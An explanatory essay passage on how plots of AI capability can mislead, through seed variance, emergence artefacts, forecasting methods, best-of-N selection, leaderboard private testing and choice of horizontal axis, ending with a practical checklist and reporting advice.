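The average score rises in a straight line, but no individual model gets the average score. If we train one model of each size and plot the five results, there is a 57% chance that the plot shows a single clean leap from 0% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. There is also a 41% chance that at least one model scores lower than the next smaller one. A reader who sees a clean leap will probably think that the ability requires a model of a certain size, but a different seed could have put the leap somewhere else.

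The real results looked much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, and then a group of successful runs appeared all at once, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer (a measure of the network's width). But this happened at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. So a skill may have a true minimum model size, and a plot with one run per size can easily overestimate it. If the skill is dangerous, that error could lead people to assume that smaller models lack it when some have it.

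The researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous counterpart of exact match. The runs still separated into two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

They repeated the experiment with a more realistic model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models did not produce a valid answer letter. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions. Across seeds,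 loss on the MMLU questions also formed more than one cluster, while loss on the training text formed only one.

The two groups of models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This matters for the evidence above because MMLU is the only test on which every research group found a jump under a graded score. At least part of that jump may come from models learning how to take the test while their knowledge of law or chemistry improves more gradually.

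Averages can also hide what a model has learned. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned English grammar makes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb makes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". On test sentences like this one, the correct rule scores 100% and the shortcut 0%. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that each follow neither rule consistently, or from a set in which seven out of ten follow the correct rule and the rest follow the shortcut.

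This is the closest the behavioural evidence comes to supporting the second claim, that something in the model changes abruptly. Runs that score either 0% or 100% seem to have learned different rules, although the researchers did not look for those rules inside the networks. We also don't know how far the result extends, because the models they trained from scratch were tiny, the Qwen models were only partly reset, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 200 times.

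### Easy and hard questions that cancel

A flat score can also result from two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks (MMLU and five from BIG-Bench). Their score for each question is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option after rescaling, so it rises towards zero as a model improves. They grouped each task's questions by difficulty, measured by the smaller models' average score on each question, and split MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten equal groups.

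As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. Suppose that four models of increasing size score 40, 50, 40 and 60 on easy questions and 20, 10, 20 and 35 on hard ones. The averages are 30, 30, 30 and 47.5, so a plot of them looks flat and then jumps. The jump comes when scores on the easy questions start to rise for the second time and both groups improve together.

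One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this answer an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but often misses a negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses. One of the easy questions asks what people make from cacao seeds. Three models from the same family, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32% respectively.

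Part of the pattern could come from the way the questions were sorted. Suppose that medium-sized models make confident random guesses while the smallest models spread their probability evenly. The questions where the confident guesses happened to be right will land in the "easy" group and the others in the "hard" group. The two groups will then move apart at medium sizes and come back together later, even if all the questions are equally difficult. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting another would settle this. There is some evidence against a pure sorting effect, since the same procedure produced no such pattern on three tasks where scores improve steadily with size. (It is also not universal among tasks with a jump: on one of the six, the easiest questions had not started to improve again by the time the overall score rose.)

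Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. Using only models from before the jump, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, then averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary sigmoid missed it. But they chose the cut-off for "before the jump" by looking at the whole plot, and the forecast depends a lot on the type of curve. For the hard questions, a polynomial of degree 2 forecast well, but degrees 4 and 6 did not. Without seeing the larger models, a forecaster would have had little reason to choose degree 2.

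### Forecasting an ability before the score moves

A row of scores at the level of guessing has no trend to extend, so a forecaster has to get some other measurement out of the small models. (Once scores have started to rise, forecasting is much easier, and OpenAI has predicted some of them from models with a thousandth of the compute.)

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, to predict the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to beat guessing. A fine-tuned model begins to do so at a higher loss than an ordinary model, and more examples raise that loss further. They describe the score as B + A × max(E − loss, 0), which stays flat at B until the loss falls below E and then rises. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples D and fitted E = k × (log D)^α + C. They then extended this curve down to the handful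 of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate E for a model without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near the level of guessing, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds, because it could easily correspond to a factor of two in model size. For Meta's Llama 2 models, they estimate that reducing the loss by a further 0.15 would require going from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters.

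The method also predicts only a short way ahead. When Snell and colleagues removed the more advanced copies from the fit, they could still predict the jump on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute needed for it, but the other two tasks required models with about half. Predictions from further back failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. They also made one forecast that they could not check, because no Llama 2 model was large enough. They predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve the difficult programming problems of the APPS benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

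An approach that takes less compute is to use the token-level measurements of Patel and colleagues, which show how well a model follows somebody else's solution. Predictions of final accuracy from these measurements were off by between 0.1 points on MMLU and 6.9 on a set of science questions. The researchers also used them to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had held back. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss. On those difficult tests, they could predict how the measurements would change over a fourfold increase in compute, but they did not predict accuracy, which a forecaster of jumps would most want to know.

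The most accurate long-range forecasts so far use hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its beginning or the whole text with some words masked. Small models that score near zero on the original problems can solve some of them with a hint, and their scores rise smoothly as the hint gets longer. The researchers fitted a single sigmoid to scores as a function of hint length and compute, then used it to predict a large model's score with no hint.

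This works because a hint raises the odds of a correct answer as much as some amount of extra compute would. In a simplified, made-up case, the log-odds of a correct answer are 2 × (C − 23) + 8 × H, where C is the base-10 logarithm of the compute and H is the fraction of the solution revealed.

| Compute | No hint | Quarter of solution | Half of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
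| 10²¹ | 2% | 12% | 50% |

Along the table's diagonals, giving a model a quarter of the solution raises its score as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Giving it half raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase, so a model with 10²³ should score 50% without any hint. Somebody who had only the first column would have to extrapolate from 0.2% and 2%, which in practice are hard to tell apart from zero.

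van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. The largest scores 25.9% on GSM8K. Using only models with a thousandth of its compute or less, they forecast this to within 3 points, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the worst case for the ordinary method, it predicted nearly 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%.

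Hints in the prompt still did worse than the ordinary method in 2 of 19 comparisons. The thousandfold forecast needed another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each word. For other model families, the stronger models available gave poor forecasts. Training with several random seeds at most model sizes reduced the average error on Delphi to 3.3 points, from 10.2 with the one original run per size.

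The claim that nobody could have predicted the jump on GSM8K no longer holds, at least in hindsight. Apart from the APPS prediction, all these forecasts concern models that already existed, and a researcher who can see the result can adjust the method until it works. The methods also need someone to name the task in advance and supply examples or worked solutions, so they can't be used to predict an ability that no one has thought of testing.

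### Six steps for checking an emergence claim

The steps below test the claims that the score jumps and that nobody could have predicted it. To find out whether something changes abruptly inside the model, researchers have to study the network itself, which is most worthwhile for jumps that pass the first five steps. Anyone with a model's outputs and probabilities can do steps 1 and 5. Step 2 requires running the model again, and steps 3 and 4 usually require the developer's help.

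1. **Use a graded metric.** Mark the same answers again with partial credit, and draw a line at the score of a model that ignores the question. Count only improvement beyond that line.
2. **Use a larger test set.** On four-option questions, pure guessing will usually score anywhere from 17% to 33% if there are 100 questions, and from 22% to 28% if there are 1,000. A model at 30% may or may not have left the flat part of the curve, depending on the size of the test.
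3. **Train with several seeds.** Plot every run, since the average can hide two groups. If 30% of runs at some size would succeed, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, and ten runs will all fail about 3% of the time.
4. **Fill in the intermediate sizes.** If new models cost too much, use copies saved during the training of a larger one and plot them by loss. Both Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes score about the same at equal loss, as long as the training text and design are the same.
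5. **Split the questions by difficulty.** Sort them with models that do not appear on the plot. If the groups move in opposite directions before the jump, the flat stretch was hiding changes that a forecaster could have used.
6. **Make a prediction in advance.** Using only models from before the jump, write down the size or loss at which the score should rise, with a range, before anyone tests the larger model. If the score rises within the range, the jump was predictable, however steep it looks on the plot.

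## Checking what was left out: tasks, models and runs

The checks so far concern the results that appear on a plot. The choice of which results to leave off can produce a trend by itself, which statisticians call a selection effect. This can happen without any dishonesty. For example, a team may reasonably try ten versions of a model and release the best one, but the score it publishes for that version will probably be too high.

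### The best of several runs

A test score is an estimate, since another set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 50% accuracy on 100 questions, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and about 95% of such scores fall between 40% and 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and with 1,000 questions it is still 1.6 points.

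Now suppose the team tests ten equally good versions and reports the highest score. The versions differ only in luck, so the team is reporting the luckiest one. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy.

| Equally good tries | Expected excess of the best score | On 100 questions | On 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 points | 0 points |
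| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 3.6 |

An ordinary error bar doesn't correct for this, because the team draws it around the inflated score.

The table assumes that the tries are independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Their scores therefore differ less by chance, and picking the best one inflates the result less. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the size of this effect when a developer enters its best variant on a leaderboard. In their examples, to count as evidence that the developer has a better model, the best of 27 related variants needs as large a lead over a competitor as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

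Outsiders can't tell where in that range a real case falls, because they never see the other variants. Where it falls also depends on how the score is calculated. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of a small model on two tests, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. With all the questions pooled, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. It was only 0.46 on the plain average of the two test scores, which the leaderboard in their study uses to rank models. The smaller test counts for half of that average and is much noisier, and the versions resembled each other less on it.

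They then checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small relative to ordinary sampling error to count as evidence, even if the developer had tested only one variant. One of the remaining three would lose its support if the developer had tested three or more variants. So hidden variants matter for only a few of these claims.

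### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and tried to identify the unnamed models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could test many variants and make only the score of the one they chose public.

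Singh's team also tried this by entering two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the experiment was meant to show this noise. A developer who can keep the score of 1069 and discard the 1052 gains four places by luck. The ranges were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% ranges, the highest-rated of 27 equally good, independent variants would on average be rated about 21 points too high.

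LMArena has a stronger case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants' ratings differ, which the researchers had to assume. By the formula behind the table above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as people cast new votes on the released model.

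New votes remove luck but not real differences between the variants, so a variant whose style appeals to the site's voters will keep its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But it is a problem for anyone who plots Arena ratings as a measure of general capability, since the winning variant may be no better at anything else.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says it had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the researchers work. The researchers want every score published and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena instead promised that if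 a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Meta told *The Verge* in April 2025 that it experiments with all types of custom variants. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. When a table combines the best scores of several variants, no single model that people can use achieves all of those scores.

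### A line through the record-holders

Many charts of AI progress show only the models that set a record, or draw the trend line through only those models. Such a line can never fall, and it will rise even when no model is better than any other.

Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 50%, each takes a 100-question test once, and the total number of models grows fivefold every year.

| Year | Models so far | Expected record | Expected average |
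|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 57.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 61.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 250 | 64.1% | 50% |

The record rises by 11 points in three years even though the models don't improve. The yearly gains shrink only slowly because the growing number of models keeps producing higher scores by chance. The last record-holder's expected score on 100 new questions would be 50%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Their data covered 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. They drew many smaller random sets of tasks from the 500, ranked the entries on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the size of the sets, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leading score. The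 record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. (The estimate comes from a snapshot of February 2026, so it is only a rough guide to the luck in each earlier record.)

The method was tested on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on one half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's first score was off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it can't detect hidden variants or models trained on the answers.

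None of this casts doubt on the long-run trend on SWE-bench Verified. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026, far more than a point or two of luck could explain. That much luck does matter when somebody announces a new leader or calculates the pace of progress from a few months of records.

A line through the record scores is also the right one for some purposes, such as judging what the most capable available model can do, where an average wouldn't help. But it doesn't describe models in general, and it isn't evidence that new models are never worse than old ones.

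The rules for including models can shape a chart even when it shows more than record-setting models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) discloses the rules for the dataset behind Epoch AI's index. The dataset favours highly cited models and leaves out those heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many special-purpose agents built for SWE-bench Verified. A little over half of its models count as "notable", and one way to qualify is to achieve a top score. Because some models are included for doing well, the average model in the dataset is probably better than the average model in the world.

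Leaving models out can also make progress look slower than it is. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, a chart of public models may level off while the internal ones continue to improve.

### Tests that separate the current models

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises benchmark designers to choose tasks on which the leading models score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a new benchmark "already dead" if the best model scores 80% on the day it is released. This is sensible advice for comparing models, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them.

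A benchmark enters the charts when models score near the bottom of its sigmoid curve and leaves when they approach the top, so readers see one steep climb after another. The climbs are real, but their steepness depends partly on the difficulty the designers chose. Skills that models had already mastered, or at which all models have been mediocre for years, rarely appear on these charts.

Choosing which tests to plot can also produce a false plateau. Several leading models score above 90% on the exam benchmark MMLU, so a chart of MMLU alone would now be almost flat. Someone arguing that AI has stalled could also choose a new test on which every model scores near zero. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of saturation in 60 benchmarks, notes that saturation isn't always bad, since it can mean that models have solved the task.

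Developers choose among the available benchmarks when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% were used by only one developer and 39% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. This makes it hard to compare models from different companies, or even from the same company, using announcements alone.

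This is not proof of cherry-picking. Some of the models had different purposes, and many of the benchmarks were new. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents that developers publish with a model. When *SLR-Eval* surveyed those documents along with the announcements, coding benchmarks looked less scattered. The survey covered 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026:

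| Coding benchmark | Releases that report it |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 |
| HumanEval | 1 |

HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, has almost disappeared from the releases. SWE-bench Verified, on which the best score is now 97%, appears in fewer than half of them.

A score may be missing for several reasons, including that the model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The best models already score near the maximum on both tests. The paper attributes many such gaps to this saturation, but adds that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Rival models' scores can help a reader judge whether saturation is the reason. It is plausible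 if they score above 90% on the missing test, and much less plausible if they score 40%.

The scores that developers do publish seem mostly accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant. The published score was higher in six of the eight cases, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but Epoch's results have a standard error of two to three points. Large exaggerations on GPQA are therefore unlikely for those models, but the comparison couldn't have detected small ones, and it didn't cover tests whose results a developer chose not to publish.

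Independent researchers can inherit developers' choices of benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected some of its benchmarks because they appeared in the release reports of at least two of five developers. This is a reasonable way to find influential tests, but a trend plotted from the same list would cover only the skills that developers like to advertise. Studies of scaling face a similar problem. When Lourie and colleagues reanalysed 46 tasks, they found predictable scaling on only a minority.

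### Kurzweil's milestones

The choice of data points can make progress appear to accelerate. One example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating steadily.

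Someone could get such a line just by listing recent milestones more densely than old ones, for example by making each milestone one tenth as old as the one before.

| Years ago | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

The gap is always 0.9 times the age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9), which is a perfectly straight line on log-log axes.

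People might choose in roughly this way without meaning to, because they know more about recent events and care more about them. If important events happen at a constant rate, but the chance of somebody listing an event is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain about as many events from between 10 and 100 years ago as from between 100 million and a billion years ago. The gaps will on average be proportional to age, and the points will scatter around a straight line. If the person had chosen events of all ages with equal probability, the points would scatter around a horizontal line instead.

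The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early milestones on Kurzweil's chart were arbitrary. Kurzweil's answer is a second chart that plots key events from 15 lists, by sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These events also fall near a straight line.

Kurzweil's use of 15 lists is a good answer to the charge that he picked convenient events, but a weak answer to the charge that he favoured the recent past. The people who wrote the lists all lived at about the same time, and combining lists reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that a chart of this kind, drawn at any date in the past, would have shown events speeding up towards that date.

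Kelly's point can be tested with an encyclopaedia from 1900. If plotting its major events gives just as straight a line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards 1900, then the choice of events explains much of the pattern. History could still have accelerated, but that is better judged from quantities that don't depend on anyone's list of important events, such as world population or energy use.

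### Benchmarks that change along with the models

AI charts may have a similar problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that release timing and benchmark design can both make progress appear to accelerate.

Lewis illustrates the effect of release timing with an imagined chart of the best model's rank. A company expects to have a much stronger model in six months. If it releases nothing until then, the chart goes up by one rank. If it releases 100 small upgrades in the meantime, the chart goes up by 100 ranks and seems to show extraordinarily fast progress, although the final model is the same. Few people would defend rank as a measure of capability, and a score is less vulnerable because the small upgrades add up to the same total gain. But release schedules still determine how many dots a chart has and when they appear.

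The argument about benchmark design concerns Epoch AI's index, which estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and steepness a for each benchmark. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). On a benchmark with a = 1, a model must gain three units of capability to go from 27% to 88%. With a = 1.5, it needs two. If capability grows by one unit a year, this takes three years on the first benchmark and two on the second. Someone comparing the two curves would think that progress had sped up by 50%.

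The index should correct for this, because it estimates each benchmark's steepness. The correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. It also requires models that have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

Lewis thinks this could explain why the index began to rise faster in mid-2024. Around then, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. The index estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that is less steep than most of the new ones, shows no acceleration. METR's chart of task lengths also bends in 2024, but Lewis suspects that its mix of tasks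 has a similar flaw. If so, the two charts don't confirm each other.

The evidence also fits a real acceleration. Reasoning models may have been a large advance, and the index may have estimated the new benchmarks' steepness correctly. Older benchmarks may seem less steep only because most of the models tested on them were recent ones that scored near the top. Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". By the same argument, new benchmarks could hide a real acceleration if they covered a wider range of difficulty than old ones.

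Giving the same questions to many models from before and after 2024 would help with this. The questions would have to be hard enough that the new models don't score near 100% and easy enough that the old ones don't score near zero.

### What an honest plot discloses

Readers can't correct for missing results they don't know about. Whoever makes the plot should therefore report every run, including all random seeds and any versions the developer never released, and state the rule for leaving out models or tasks. They should also publish the prompts and settings, which others need to repeat the test. Finally, they should explain what the error bars cover, because bars that cover only the choice of questions leave out the variation between seeds.

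Fixing the tasks before testing starts also helps, because nobody can then choose them based on the results. Researchers can still replace a saturated test with a harder one. If they run some older models on the new test and keep reporting results on the old one for a while, readers can see whether a change in the trend coincides with the change of test.

Few developers do all of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological risks against STREAM, a reporting checklist, and found that practice varied considerably. It recommends that developers state publicly, before testing, what kind of results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. If publishing a detail could help someone cause harm, the paper suggests sharing it with an independent third party instead.

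For a made-up plot, an adequate caption could be as short as this:

> This plot shows the accuracy of all 18 models we tested between January and June, including four unreleased ones. We finalized the 400 questions in December and later removed seven with wrong answer keys (list attached). Each model answered every question five times with the same prompt. Dots show averages, and bars show 95% ranges for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For the two models trained with three seeds each, we show all three runs. The solid line is fitted to all models, and the dashed line connects the record-setting models.

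Most captions contain much less, but the reader can usually at least find the number of questions and estimate how easily chance could produce a result. On a 500-question test where models score around 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. A model four points above the trend is then 2.2 standard errors above it, about what one would expect from the best of 50 equally good tries.

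## Checking the horizontal axis: size, compute, loss, money or date

Even a plot that leaves nothing out can mislead through its horizontal axis. Two models at the same position on that axis share the same value of one quantity but may differ in every other way. If something else changes along with that quantity, their combined effect will look like the effect of that quantity alone.

| Horizontal axis | What two models at the same position share | What may still differ |
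|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size | Amount and quality of training text, later training |
| Training compute | Number of arithmetic operations in training | Quality of the text, design, computation used per answer |
| Loss | Average success at predicting one body of text | Later training, skill with other kinds of text |
| Cost | Money spent | Hardware prices, efficiency |
| Date | Time of release | All of the above |

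### Model size and training compute

A size axis ignores how much text a model was trained on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that no model can go below. Researchers fit the other constants to data. Training takes about 6 × p × d arithmetic operations.

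In a made-up example, loss is 1.7 + 0.5/p^0.3 + 2/d^0.3, where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens, both in billions. A model with 100 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens has a loss of 2.19. A model with 20 billion parameters and 1,500 billion tokens uses the same compute and has a loss of 2.13. On a plot with size on the horizontal axis, the smaller model sits far to the left and still does better, so a reader might suspect a clever new design, when the improvement came from training on five times as much text.

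A size axis that runs from GPT-3 to later models mixes the effect of size with a change in how much text developers used. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that developers should increase size much faster than data, and as a result they trained the early large models on too little text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that size and data should grow at the same rate. A size axis also gives a model the same position before and after reinforcement learning, however much its scores improve.

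Plotting against training compute takes care of the amount of text but not its quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with the combinations. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data was worth 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes was worth 3.7 times as much. If the two factors multiply, a model built the 2025 way would match a 2019-style model that used 44 times its compute. (These were tiny models, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the factors may be different for the largest models.)

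Tuning can also distort a size or compute axis. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Lourie and colleagues tried many settings at random, and 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So a team that tries four random settings at each size has a 28% chance of getting close to the best result for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Some of the apparent benefit of size then comes from the larger model being easier to tune. With 4 settings per size, the researchers could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

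### Equal steps on a logarithmic cost axis

On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase covers the same distance. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed charts that plotted the test scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 against inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. The scores rose steadily along a logarithmic axis, but Ord argued that this is poor scaling, typical of brute force, because each equal gain in score multiplies the compute required.

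A made-up model that gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in cost shows the problem:

| Cost per question | Score | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | |
| $10 | 40% | $0.45 |
| $100 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $45 |

These four dots form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the first three fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot, and a long, shallow line connects the third to the fourth.

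To separate progress from spending, we can plot score against cost per question and check whether the whole line moves. Suppose the old model needed $100 per question to score 60%. A new model that scores 60% at $10 is a real advance. But if the new model scores 80% at $1,000 and that point is on the old model's line, the old model might have done just as well with the same budget. A chart with release dates on the horizontal axis would show both cases as a rise.

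The gains can still be valuable when costs rise. If the price of computation falls by 90% a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 in three years. And $1,000 is already a small price for some answers, such as whether a famous conjecture is true.

People also disagree about how much recent progress came from spending more per answer. The safety research group Redwood Research thinks most of it probably didn't come from spending that developers can't sustain. A comment on the group's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of the length of task models can complete. If task length doubles every four months and cost per task doubles every two months, then after a year tasks are 8 times as long and cost 64 times as much, so an hour's worth of work costs 8 times as much. If cost per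 task doubles only every six months, it rises fourfold over the year, and an hour's worth of work costs half as much as before.

### Dates

Plotting capability against release date holds nothing else fixed. The slope of the trend is the combined effect of larger budgets, better training text, better methods and cheaper hardware.

We can split the slope into parts if we know how fast each input grows. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that better data and recipes have the same effect as a further 1.9-fold increase in compute each year, about the yearly average implied by Patel and Han's factor of 44. On a logarithmic scale, fourfold growth is 0.60 of a tenfold step and 1.9-fold growth is 0.28 of one, so the score rises by 8.8 points a year. If developers stopped adding compute, the score would rise by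 only 2.8 points a year, but a reader who had only the date axis would see a steady line until the slowdown began.

For some purposes a date axis is still the right one. A government that wants rules in place before models reach some ability needs to know the year, and a compute forecast doesn't help much until someone converts it into a date. Developers also often keep their compute figures secret, while release dates are public.

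### Loss and the 46 tasks

Loss reflects model size, training text and compute in a single number, so it is an attractive horizontal axis. A forecaster could use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss and then read its benchmark score off a curve of score against loss. Several groups, including Du and colleagues, found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same.

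Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the curve of score against loss is regular enough to extrapolate. They used published results from Gadre and colleagues, who trained models on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. In the regular case, the score y follows y = a × e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss, so a plot of y against e^(cx) is a straight line that one can extend to better models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed this pattern.

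The researchers sorted the remaining 28 tasks into five groups. On "inverse" tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, and on "nonmonotonic" tasks they changed direction. "Noisy" tasks had an upward trend with a lot of scatter, and "trendless" tasks had no visible trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The same models can therefore support contradictory stories, depending on which tasks somebody plots. Here are made-up scores for four models on three tasks:

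| Loss | Regular task | Breakthrough task | Inverse task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 30% | 25% | 60% | 38% |
| 3.1 | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
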